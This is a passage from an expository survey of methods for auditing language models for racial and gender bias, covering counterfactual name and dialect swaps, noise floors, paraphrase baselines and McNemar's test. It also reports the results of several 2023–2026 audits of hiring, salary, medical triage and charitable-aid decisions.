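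Hofmann and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. They compared some tweets with their standard English translations, so that both versions had the same meaning. They also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, because speakers of different dialects tend to write about different things, and translation removes that difference. Both comparisons gave similar results. Tests with Appalachian English and with randomly corrupted text indicated that a general bias against dialects or errors could not explain the stereotypes. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found much the same in German. On every trait except friendliness, the models showed more bias against dialect than against standard German in which a program had altered about half the words.

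These controls rule out some explanations but don't isolate race. The models may also be responding to informality, class, or the kinds of website where such sentences usually appear.

Newer models show the same conflict between cues. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about people described in short texts. A Black name raised the share of people called hireable in every model, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. African American English lowered it in every model, by an average of 30.5 points. The two experiments used different texts, and the second had only 15 pairs of self-introductions, so the sizes of the effects are not comparable, though their opposite directions are still striking. Törnberg suspects that training has overcorrected for discrimination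 by name, which auditors look for most often, and left the response to dialect largely unchanged.

Törnberg also reports a 77-point gap on whether a text sounds professional, and argues that nothing in the dialect's grammar justifies it. This is weaker evidence of prejudice, because "professional" partly means "written in the style that employers expect", and the model's ratings could be an accurate description of that convention rather than an endorsement of it. Asking whether the writer should be hired is a better test, at least for jobs that don't depend on formal writing.

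Measured bias can also depend on whether a model sees the two versions together or separately. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three newer models to rate the same translated tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness, and found a wider gap between the versions when a model saw both together. An auditor who submits each version in a separate run, as in an ordinary attribute swap, could therefore underestimate the bias of a model that ranks candidates against one another. Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse, and they present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' result. But Hofmann and colleagues' prompts named African Americans, not the dialect, and the two labels may differ in effect for the same reason that other cues do.

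### Labels that make a sentence strange

Many tests insert the label into a template, which is a fixed sentence with a gap, such as "Everything I know about ___ culture I've learned from my mother". In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) filled such gaps with the names of six racial groups and asked models to judge the sentiment of each sentence. Many of the models misclassified positive or neutral sentences about White people as negative more often than such sentences about most other groups. Taken at face value, this would mean the models are biased against White people.

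Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the edit changes only the protected attribute. American writers tend to mention a person's race only when the person is not White, so "Black president" is a more natural phrase than "White president". Linguists call the form that gets the extra word *marked*. Changing "Black" to "White" in a template therefore also turns a common kind of phrase into a rare one, and models may make more mistakes on rare phrases.

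The researchers did not test this hypothesis directly. It does not explain why sentences about African Americans often had a similar excess of negative judgements, even though that label is normal. The edit also changes the meaning of some templates. "A splendid show of White heritage" may remind a reader of white nationalism, unlike "a splendid show of Hispanic heritage". The problem may have shrunk, since the largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters and the newest ones, from 2023 and 2024, had some of the smallest gaps.

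Leaving the label out doesn't give a neutral version either. In Tonneau and colleagues' study, Llama and OLMo-2 guessed that nearly all users without a cue were White, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown". An auditor who compares "Black applicant" with "applicant" may therefore be comparing Black with White in one model and Black with an unspecified race in another.

### Edited faces

Changing only one attribute is harder in a photograph than in text, where the auditor can replace a single word. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used a generator that turns lists of numbers into realistic faces. Moving a list in a certain direction changes an attribute such as hair length. But when the researchers shortened the hair, the faces also began to look more masculine, presumably because the two attributes go together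 in the generator's training photographs. They corrected this by choosing a direction for each attribute at right angles to the directions for all the others. Some edits still missed their target, so the researchers asked five people to rate each attribute of each face and used those ratings as the truth.

They then tested two programs that classify faces as male or female. An earlier study, which used photographs of members of parliament, had found the most errors on dark-skinned women. On the generated faces, skin tone had no consistent effect, but the programs made more errors on women with shorter hair. In the photographs, hair length was correlated with skin tone, and almost no light-skinned women had short hair. Hair length may therefore partly explain why the earlier study found the most errors on dark-skinned women.

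Newer editing tools are much better but still change more than the auditor asks for. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) mentions earlier work in which a request to make a woman look like a CEO could produce a man. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a Google image model to make ten versions of each of 48 real photographs of people in six occupations, covering five racial groups and two sexes. They instructed the model to keep the clothes, lighting, pose, expression and approximate age, and to alter the hair only where the result would otherwise look implausible.

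The intended race and sex were recognisable in 97.9 per cent of the edited pictures, which shows that the edits changed what they were meant to change, but not that they changed nothing else. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some edits also affected apparent age, expression, hair or the collar, and they don't claim to have isolated race or sex from everything people perceive along with it.

When forced to choose which of two versions of a picture showed the higher earner, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to choose men over women and rarely chose Black women. When the question was whom a user would feel safer approaching, they tended to choose women. A forced choice can turn a tiny preference into a consistent one, so Chen and colleagues also asked for salary recommendations, with the same biography under every face. Changing the face still changed the recommended salary,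 but the direction varied with the model and the occupation. On multiple-choice salary questions, Gemini's answers differed less between groups on the edited pictures than on an existing set of ordinary photographs. Differences in clothing and background may therefore explain part of the gap on the ordinary photographs, although the two sets also contain different people.

### Can race be changed on its own?

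More careful editing would solve these problems only if there were a version of the input that changed race and nothing else. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019) that there is not. The philosopher Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann applied the argument to machine learning in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). It runs roughly as follows:

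1. A test isolates the effect of race or sex only if that attribute can change while everything else stays fixed.
2. Race and sex, in the sense that matters for discrimination, are social positions. Being Black in the United States is not just a matter of skin or ancestry, but also of the institutions, expectations and meanings that American society attaches to them.
3. Many of the things that a causal graph shows as effects of race or sex are therefore part of what the category is.
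4. A thing cannot change while its own parts stay fixed.
5. So no test can isolate the effect of race or sex.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A goalkeeper's right to handle the ball is part of what a goalkeeper is, not an effect of being one, and a player without it would just be another defender. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that many supposed effects of sex are likewise part of what sex is. If so, Kusner and colleagues' causal graphs are mistaken from the start, because an arrow from sex to career gaps is correct only if sex is separate from the social arrangements behind those gaps.

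The argument is weaker against edits to a single feature. Even if naming customs help to make up a racial category, nobody needs a particular name to belong to it. A Black man called Greg is still Black, so an auditor can change the name and keep the rest. Kohler-Hausmann would answer that the rest changes meaning, because an employer may read the same line of a résumé differently depending on the applicant's race. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that better résumés helped applicants with White-sounding names more than those with Black-sounding names, which fits this answer. Their result shows that the name and the qualifications interact, but a researcher can measure that interaction by varying both.

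The main reply is to study the effect of perceived race rather than race itself. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed this in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011). A researcher can vary the decision-maker's perception of race by changing the name on a résumé. Balakrishnan and colleagues take the same approach with faces. The people in their generated images don't exist and have no sex or race, so the researchers use "gender" to mean what a casual observer would report seeing. The approach suits language models well, because a model's only information about the applicant is the text.

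This keeps the experiment valid, but it then measures only the effect of a particular signal on a particular model, not a general effect of race. Even the term "perceived race" may overstate what the model infers from the signal. People in Chicago confirmed that Bertrand and Mullainathan's names suggested the intended race, but GPT-5.2 usually did not guess "Black" from a Black name, and OLMo-2 responded to dialect without ever guessing "Black".

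The reply also leaves the auditor to decide what counts as part of the signal. If the auditor uses only names common among the children of graduates, class stays roughly constant, but the test shows how the model treats an unrepresentative group of Black applicants. With typical names, class varies too, but the test is closer to what most Black applicants would experience. Both choices are defensible, but they answer different questions, and choosing between them requires a view about how race and class are related. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that tests for discrimination depend on such views.

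However, the auditor doesn't have to isolate race to show that a decision is faulty. Neither Greg Baker's name nor its class connotations affect whether he can repay $300,000. If the model consistently turns him down when his name is changed to Jamal Jones, it violates the invariance requirement, whether it is responding to race, class or an unfamiliar name. Dialect edits are harder to judge, because an applicant's writing is irrelevant to a mortgage but may matter for a job as an editor. To call the fault racial discrimination, the auditor also needs evidence that the pattern follows race, for example from comparing Black and White names that suggest the same class and are equally common.

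## When is a changed answer evidence of discrimination?

Suppose a bank's model approves Greg Baker's application but turns it down when the name is Jamal Jones. The model may be responding to the race that the name suggests. But it might also have changed its answer if the auditor had simply run the first application again, or had changed some other word. Each explanation needs its own control:

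- To measure random variation, the auditor runs the same input several times. The *noise floor* is how often the answer changes.
- To measure sensitivity to rewording, the auditor makes harmless edits of the same size as the name swap. How often the answer changes then is the *paraphrase baseline*.
- To find an effect of the protected attribute, the auditor checks whether the flips go mostly against one group, and whether harmless edits produce the same imbalance.

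### The same input, run twice

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so its answer can differ between runs. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in medical decisions. The researchers gave six models the same 16 invented patient descriptions, in most cases ten times each, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per patient. Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions differed in 8.7 per cent of the comparisons between two runs. The figure was 2.2 per cent for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9 per cent for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. The overall rate of disagreement between runs, called the noise floor, ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent across the six models. Because the rate varies by model and by decision, an auditor can't use a figure measured for a different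 model or decision.

Developers can reduce the randomness by setting a model's *temperature* to zero, which makes it always pick the most probable word. This removed all disagreement in three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer, and most of it in the fourth. But a model they used through an online service still disagreed with itself in 2.3 per cent of comparisons. Earlier researchers traced such differences to rounding errors that depend on how the service groups requests. If the bank runs its model at a higher temperature, an audit at zero also tests a different system from the one applicants face.

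It may seem that an auditor could subtract the noise floor from the flip rate and treat the rest as bias. Let *p* be the chance that the model approves an application under a White name and *q* the chance under a Black name. With one run of each version, the chance of a flip is

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)=\tfrac12\big[2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)\big]+(p-q)^2$$

The term in square brackets is the sum of the two noise floors, so half of it is their average. The name adds only the square of the difference it makes to the approval rate. If the model approves an application 50 per cent of the time under the White name and 40 per cent under the Black name, the two floors are 50 and 48 per cent. Their average is 49 per cent and the expected flip rate is 50 per cent, so a ten-point gap in approvals raises the flip rate by one point.

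If the auditor measures the floor under only one name, the flip rate can even fall below that floor. For example, if the approval rate is 70 per cent under the first name and 80 per cent under the second, the floor for the first name is 42 per cent and the expected flip rate is 38 per cent.

A flip rate within the noise baseline is not evidence of fairness. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) reports that demographic edits flipped at most 4.7 per cent of decisions in each of ten domains, within a noise baseline of 5 per cent, and infers that models' safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective. The flip rates alone don't support that inference, because if all the flips in a domain went against the same group, a flip rate of 4.7 per cent would be a gap of 4.7 percentage points between groups.

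One flip is also weak evidence about an individual applicant. To find out whether the name affects the decision on Greg Baker's application, the auditor has to run both versions many times and compare the approval rates.

### Rewording as a baseline

Repeated runs measure how much answers vary when the text stays the same, but a name swap changes the text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue that every such edit is a compound treatment, because it changes both the attribute and the wording. They tested two models derived from DeepSeek-R1 on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, excluding those where the patient's gender is relevant.

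Swapping the patient's gender changed the smaller model's answer on 14.9 per cent of the questions, and rewording one sentence changed it on 14.1 per cent. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so the 14.9 per cent is not strong evidence that gender affects the model's diagnoses. For the larger model, the figures were 7.4 and 6.0 per cent. That difference is statistically significant, so gender did have some effect beyond rewording, but a much smaller one than the 7.4 per cent alone suggests.

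The comparison is fair only if the two edits are about the same size. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of *tokens* (words or parts of words) they reworded in patient descriptions from 5 to 60 per cent, the share of changed answers to one question rose from 6 to 14 per cent. If the edits differ in size, the larger one would look more harmful simply because it changes more words. For example, a gender swap that alters two words would look harmless next to a complete rewrite.

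The researchers therefore counted the tokens that each swap changed and asked another language model for a paraphrase that changed the same share of tokens, to within half a percentage point. The model had up to 50 attempts. If none was close enough, they generally used the closest one that changed a smaller share than the target. For one patient, the gender swap changed a single token, and the matching paraphrase turned a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache". Matching worked for 98 per cent of the gender edits, but much less well for edits that rewrote most of the text.

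A paraphrase can also change the meaning by accident. "Fairly intense" may suggest slightly more pain than "somewhat intense", and a good model might respond to that. These accidental changes raise the baseline and make a real effect of gender harder to detect.

### Earlier findings, tested again

Several published findings of bias had no paraphrase baseline. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) edited patient descriptions and asked both clinicians and language models whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed resources such as a laboratory test. They reported that edits to gender and style influenced the models more than the clinicians.

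Yang and colleagues repeated part of the study on 100 descriptions, with two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The four kinds of edit were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding words of uncertainty such as "maybe", and adding colourful language. With three questions, five measures of change and two models, this gave 120 tests against the paraphrase baseline. Only 5 showed a significantly larger change than paraphrasing. All 5 involved colourful language and the smaller model, and none involved gender.

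Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 changed the answers more than repeated runs of the unedited text did (the noise floor), but only two of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. Part of the drop from 14 to two may come from the method, because the two comparisons used different statistics and the second was more demanding.

Yang and colleagues also re-examined Q-Pain, a 2021 study that found racial disparities in how models recommended pain treatment. Using the same model, GPT-2 Large, they compared eight groups of patients in pairs and found a significant difference in 5 of the 28 comparisons. In 4 of those 5, a paraphrase of matching size also had a significant effect. They then tested two Llama models on DiscrimEval, a 2023 benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people. Some raw effects were large. For example, describing the person as Black instead of White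 raised the larger model's odds of answering "yes" enough to turn a 50 per cent chance into 73 per cent. But none of the 14 contrasts in race, gender or age exceeded the paraphrase baseline. The original DiscrimEval study used a different model, Claude 2.0, so this result does not contradict it.

Most of these tests measured only whether the demographic edit changed the output more than a paraphrase did, not whether the changes favoured one group.

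### Shifts that do not change the answer

Yang and colleagues tested the direction of changes in two cases. On the Q-Pain descriptions, they compared Black and Asian patients with White ones in three models, and found no significant bias against either group relative to paraphrasing. They found a clear gender bias when they asked two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, to name the person's occupation in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. They measured the answer in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of "professor" and the probability of "nurse". Rewriting a biography to describe a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce so consistent a shift.

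But the gender swap flipped only 0.7 per cent more of the larger model's answers than paraphrasing did. The model was so confident about most biographies that a shift of 0.5 in the log-odds made no visible difference. Such a shift lowers the probability of "professor" from 50 to 38 per cent, but if the log-odds start at 15, the probability stays above 99.999 per cent.

A flip rate registers a change only when the probability crosses the boundary between two answers. A fall in the probability of approval from 95 to 85 per cent leaves the most probable answer the same, though it means that the model has become less favourable to the applicant. Measures that use the probabilities themselves register such changes. One of them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the two sets of probabilities, *P* and *Q*, with their average *M*:

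$$\mathrm{JSD}=\tfrac12\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)}+\tfrac12\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

Here *k* runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 when the probabilities are identical, and it is never more than 1. For the fall from 95 to 85 per cent, it is 0.02, while the flip rate is 0.

This makes the most difference when a model nearly always gives the same answer. The smaller Llama model classified 99 of the 100 patients as needing further resources, so hardly any edit could change its answer. In simulations, the divergence detected most moderate effects, while measures based on yes-or-no answers detected them little more often than they raised false alarms. However, the auditor needs the model's probabilities to calculate the divergence, and some companies don't release them. The divergence also has no sign, so it can't show which group was worse off. Yang and colleagues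 used the change in log-odds to show this.

The biographies also show why an effect of gender is not automatically discrimination. In most countries, a nurse is far more likely to be a woman than a man, so someone guessing a stranger's occupation might reasonably use gender as a clue. The same effect would be hard to defend in a model that recommends people for jobs.

### Which way the answers change

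An auditor who sees only yes-or-no decisions can still test direction by counting the flips each way. The usual method is a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which the model approves only the version with the White name, and *c* the number in which it approves only the version with the Black name. The statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

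If the name makes no difference to the chance of approval, a flip is equally likely to go either way, however noisy the model is. The auditor therefore needs only one run of each version. McNemar's test takes the difference between the number of flips in each direction, squares it and divides by the total number of flips. If the name makes no difference, a result above 3.84 would arise less than 5 per cent of the time. With few flips, it is better to calculate the exact probability, as for a series of coin tosses.

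Suppose an auditor swaps names typical of white applicants for names typical of Black applicants on 1,000 applications, and 150 decisions flip. The flip rate is 15 per cent, whichever way the decisions change. If 75 applications lose approval and 75 gain it, McNemar's statistic is 0 and there is no sign that either set of names is favoured overall. If 100 lose approval and 50 gain it, the statistic is 50² / 150 = 16.7, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large in about one in 20,000 audits. In that case, the approval rate is 5 percentage points lower with the Black applicants' names.

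Now suppose that a harmless rewording of the same applications also flips 150 decisions. The name swap then flips no more decisions than a paraphrase does, but if its flips split 100 to 50 against the Black name, 50 more applicants in every 1,000 are turned down under that name. An auditor who compared only the flip rates might miss this bias and conclude that the model is merely unstable. The bias is smaller than the noise, but it may do more lasting harm because it keeps falling on the same group, while random errors fall on everyone and may be reversed by a second application.

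*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used hospital records to build 9,346 pairs of emergency patients, changing the gender and the invented name within each pair. Five models, all run at a temperature of zero, rated how urgently each patient needed care. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the man and the woman different ratings in 12.0 per cent of pairs. The researchers then removed the name, age and gender, which made the two texts in each pair identical. The model still gave different ratings in 11.9 per cent of pairs, so by that comparison gender had no effect.

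The direction of the flips, however, shows a gender difference. With identical texts, the flips split evenly between the two directions. With name and gender included, the model rated the woman as less urgent than the man 2.15 times as often as the reverse (roughly 765 flips against 355). This gives a McNemar statistic of about 150 and a net gap of 4.4 percentage points.

Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super shows the reverse. It changed its rating in 43.8 per cent of pairs, the highest rate of the five models under the study's standard prompt, but the net gap was just under 2 points, against men. Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender because each model's flip rate exceeds 5 per cent, a threshold they chose in advance to allow for random variation. For DeepSeek, Nemotron and Mistral-Small-3.2, removing the patient's identity did not noticeably reduce the flips, so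 these three models' flip rates don't support that conclusion. Random variation may differ between the full and the shortened texts, but a 5 per cent allowance was plainly too low for these models.

So a model can discriminate even if its flip rate matches the paraphrase baseline. The baseline is still useful for checking direction, because rewording can also shift answers in one direction. In the Q-Pain data, paraphrasing shifted GPT-2's average probability of refusing treatment in all 28 comparisons, before correction for the number of tests. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) looks for a similar imbalance in models that judge whether a text is biased, by counting how often noise in the text changes a verdict from "neutral" to "biased" and how often it does the opposite.

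In the loan example, the auditor should therefore apply McNemar's test to the paraphrases as well. If the decisions that change split 75 to 75, rewording alone doesn't explain the 100 to 50 split for the names. If the paraphrases also produce a net loss of 50 approvals, the name swap provides no evidence about race. The auditor can also make half the edits in each direction, as Yang and colleagues did with the biographies. If any edit tends to lower the score, this affects changes from man to woman and from woman to man equally, and cancels out. Neither safeguard can separate the effect of race from that of other things a name suggests, such as class.

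An even split doesn't prove fairness either, because opposite biases can cancel. In Young and Matthews' study, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Nano had a nearly balanced 1.11 flips against women for each one against men. But the ratio was 0.80 among patients aged 18 to 44 and 1.68 among those aged 65 and over.

### Comparing more than two groups

Many audits compare several groups at once and report the spread between the highest and lowest scores. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) show how this can make noise look like bias. They gave models invented job applicants, borrowers and patients, each under six names, one for each combination of three racial groups and two genders. In an early draft, they compared the spread among the six scores with the difference between two runs of the same input. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they mistook for a substantial disparity.

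It was almost entirely an artefact. Two rolls of a fair die differ by 1.9 on average, but the gap between the highest and lowest of six rolls averages 4.1, because six rolls have more chances to include an extreme one. In general, if *F*(*x*) is the probability that a score is at most *x*, the expected spread among *k* scores with no difference between the groups is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_k]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\Big[1-F(x)^k-\big(1-F(x)\big)^k\Big]\,dx$$

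For scores that follow a bell curve, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 2.53 standard deviations with six scores and 1.13 with two. The first gap is 2.25 times the second, so a model with no bias would appear to have a disparity more than twice its noise.

To correct this, the researchers used repeated runs to estimate the noise in the scores, then compared each spread with the spread that noise alone would produce among six scores. They also used a randomisation test to check whether the groups had a consistent order across profiles. The test shuffles the six group labels at random within each profile and recalculates each group's average score. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how often chance alone produces averages as far apart as the real ones. The result depends on whether differences recur from profile to profile, so a small consistent difference can pass and a wide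 spread with no consistent order fails.

The study tested three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Llama 3.1 8B, using 7,909 decisions and several kinds of prompt. Before correction, the spread exceeded the noise in 32 of 40 combinations of model, task and prompt. After correction, it exceeded the noise in 10. In most of those 10, the model was so consistent that the noise was close to zero, so the ratio of spread to noise meant little.

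The randomisation test found a consistent order in 4 of the 34 combinations in the main analysis. All four concerned hiring and came from Sonnet, Fable and Llama. In each, applicants with White male names got the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. This is the opposite of what Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers in Boston and Chicago.

The test shows that the groups differ but not which group is at a disadvantage, and it used only five names per group. However, White male names again came last, on average across models and prompts, when the researchers added twelve new applicant profiles. The lack of a clear result elsewhere is weak evidence of fairness, because with 24 profiles and two runs of each, the hiring test had only a 66 per cent chance of detecting a shift half as large as the standard deviation of the noise.

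### Many tests

An auditor who runs enough tests will find apparent discrimination even in a fair model. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 34 independent tests of a model with no bias would produce 1.7 false alarms on average, with an 83 per cent chance of at least one. Breaking the results down by age, race or type of complaint increases the number of tests. The opposite ratios for younger and older patients in GPT-4.1-Nano come from one of many such breakdowns, so they need a follow-up test on new cases.

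The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Yang and colleagues ran their MedPerturb tests in groups of 12, so a result counted as significant only if its probability was below 0.05 / 12, or about 0.004. This keeps the chance of any false alarm within each group below 5 per cent.

Such a strict threshold makes real effects easier to miss, especially in a small study. Suppose 15 of 100 pairs flip, the same rate as in the loan example. A split of 10 to 5, again a 5-point gap, could easily arise by chance. To be significant at the ordinary threshold under McNemar's exact test, the split must be at least 12 to 3. With Bonferroni's correction for 12 tests, it must be at least 14 to 1, a gap of 13 points. A study of 100 patients therefore can't rule out a gap of 5 points. To show that a gap is small, an auditor needs a larger sample and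 a different method, such as an equivalence test.

Morla and colleagues used the milder *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. The auditor ranks the results from the smallest probability to the largest. With 34 tests, the limit is 0.05 / 34 for the first result, twice that for the second, three times that for the third, and so on. The auditor finds the last result that falls below its limit, and accepts it and every result before it.

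The outcome also depends on which tests count as one family. Morla and colleagues' original plan would have yielded six findings, but they realised it counted some overlapping data twice. Removing the duplicates left the four described above, and a stricter version of the procedure would have left three. An auditor who can choose the family after seeing the results can influence the verdict, so it is best to fix the list of tests in advance.

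### When a small gap matters

Statistical significance shows that chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap, but a significant gap can still be tiny. If an auditor tests a million pairs and 150,000 flip, a split of 75,500 to 74,500 gives a McNemar statistic of 6.7, well above the threshold, although the gap in approvals is only 0.1 percentage points. That gap would affect two people a year at a bank with 2,000 annual applications from Black customers, but 10,000 people if lenders used the same model for ten million such applications.

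The effect of a small shift also depends on how many people score close to the pass mark, because only their decisions flip. In one of the four hiring results in *AgentFairBench*, Sonnet selected 24 of 48 invented applicants with White male names (50.0 per cent) and 31 of 48 with Black female names (64.6 per cent). The ratio of these rates is 0.77, just below the four-fifths threshold, and selecting one more applicant with a White male name would have put it above. An auditor would have to repeat the test on a large sample of the employer's own applicants before treating the result as evidence about real hiring.

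## What have probes found in language models that make decisions?

Researchers have used attribute swaps to test how language models make decisions about jobs, loans, medical care and charitable aid. Some found that the models favour women and minorities, and others found the opposite. Two large audits from autumn 2026 found no differences between groups that were still statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Most reported gaps are only a few percentage points, and changing the prompt can create or remove a gap of that size.

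### Claude 2.0 and 70 decisions

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 yes-or-no decisions, from approving a mortgage to granting parole. A language model wrote 96 scenarios with gaps for the person's age, race and gender. The researchers kept the 70 that made sense and in which "yes" was clearly the better outcome for the person. Filling the gaps with nine ages, five races and three genders gave 9,450 questions. Later auditors have reused these questions, known as DiscrimEval.

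For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that Claude would answer "yes", converted it to log-odds and compared it with the figure for a 60-year-old white man. A difference of 0 means equal treatment, and a difference of +1 would raise a 50 per cent chance of "yes" to 73 per cent. Claude was more favourable to women, non-binary people and all four non-white groups, and less favourable to people over 60. When names replaced the explicit labels for race and gender, most of these advantages were much smaller, and the advantage for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

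These effects kept the same direction when the researchers rewrote the questions in six other styles, although emotional language made the effects larger and a formal list of facts made them smaller. Adding a reminder that discrimination is illegal, or an instruction to ignore demographic details, cut the average difference to about 0.15. The new decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones, so the added text had not simply made Claude give everyone the same answer.

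### Hiring prompts with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed that instructions against bias can fail when the prompt looks more like a real hiring task. They gave models the résumés of IT workers, with names that signalled race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four such instructions. With a simple prompt, the interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by at most about 2 percentage points in the four open models they tested.

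They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The widest gap averaged over the four instructions was 12 points in any setting, and single instructions produced gaps of up to 15. Every gap favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

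It would be hard to predict which prompts produce a gap. When the three commercial models had to reason before answering, the gap with Meta's details disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10 per cent. (For that test the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.)

Karvonen and Marks also tested college affiliation as a cue instead of the name. They took anonymised résumés and added a line listing the candidate as an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). Howard and Georgetown are both in Washington, and Morehouse and Emory are both in Atlanta. The open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges.

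A college also signals prestige and other things, so this gap alone doesn't show that the models were responding to race. But the gap shrank sharply when the researchers neutralised the part of the models' internal activity that tracks race, which they had located using a separate set of texts. So an employer who deletes names can't assume that the model no longer responds to race. *Beyond the Name* (2026), which tested nine open models on 620 résumés, supports this. The models identified applicants' backgrounds perfectly when the remaining cues were prominent, and their results differed only when the cues were faint.

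Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found smaller gaps in a larger audit. They matched invented applicants to 6,006 real job advertisements and gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in having a Black or a White name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured the White names by 2.12 percentage points. In the field experiment the audit was based on, large American employers had favoured White names by 1.6 points. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, but ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku).

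### Lower salary estimates for women

The results for pay point in the opposite direction. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) turned each of 2,484 anonymised résumés into twelve versions, a male and a female one for each of six racial or ethnic groups. The candidate's career, education and skills were identical in all twelve. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and one each from DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral) estimated a salary for every version in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert trained in fairness.

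In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions received the higher average estimate, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent, or $756 to $2,715 a year. In eight of the ten, the gap widened when the prompt told the model to use only the name. Differences between racial groups varied by model.

However, the male and female versions differed in more than names, titles and pronouns. A man might be described as "decisive" and a "technical lead", and a woman as "empathetic" and a "people manager". These roles may involve different work, so a model could have a sound reason to estimate different salaries for them. The researchers therefore varied the name line and the descriptions separately, using 300 of the résumés and four of the models. When DeepSeek acted as a recruiter, a male name line added 1.47 per cent to its salary estimate and male descriptions added 1.03 per cent, accounting for the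 full 2.50 per cent gap.

Male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name line raised it by $911 to $1,208 in three of the four models in the recruiter role, but only in Llama in the expert role. The name line had no significant effect in GPT-4o-mini in either role. So a female name and pronouns lower the estimate in some models and settings, but less uniformly than in the original result of ten out of ten.

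### Rating, ranking and recognising the test

Lukk (2026) argues in *FairFund-Bench* that audits disagree partly because auditors ask models for different kinds of answer. Lukk wrote requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, and gave the requesters names that signalled race and gender. Fourteen models rated each request from 1 to 5, ranked several requests, or divided $10,000 among them.

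In the ratings, Black applicants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, Hispanic applicants 0.06 and Asian applicants 0.05. In the rankings, Asian applicants averaged 0.067 places behind White ones and Hispanic applicants 0.044, though the Hispanic gap could be chance. Black applicants showed no difference. Only Asian applicants clearly scored higher than White ones but ranked lower, and all these gaps are tiny. What the applicants had done mattered far more. When dividing the money, the models gave $469 more to people whose hardship had an outside cause than to people whose own choices had caused it.

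When the requests were identical except for names associated with different races, the typical model split the money equally every time. Lukk then disguised the test by giving each name a different story, and rotated the names across many prompts so that no group had better stories overall. The typical model now split the money equally only 2 per cent of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that obvious tests understate bias. But the figures overstate the increase because they average the absolute size of each model's gap, so random variation adds to the average instead of cancelling out. Equal splits have no random variation, so some of the rise would appear even in unbiased models.

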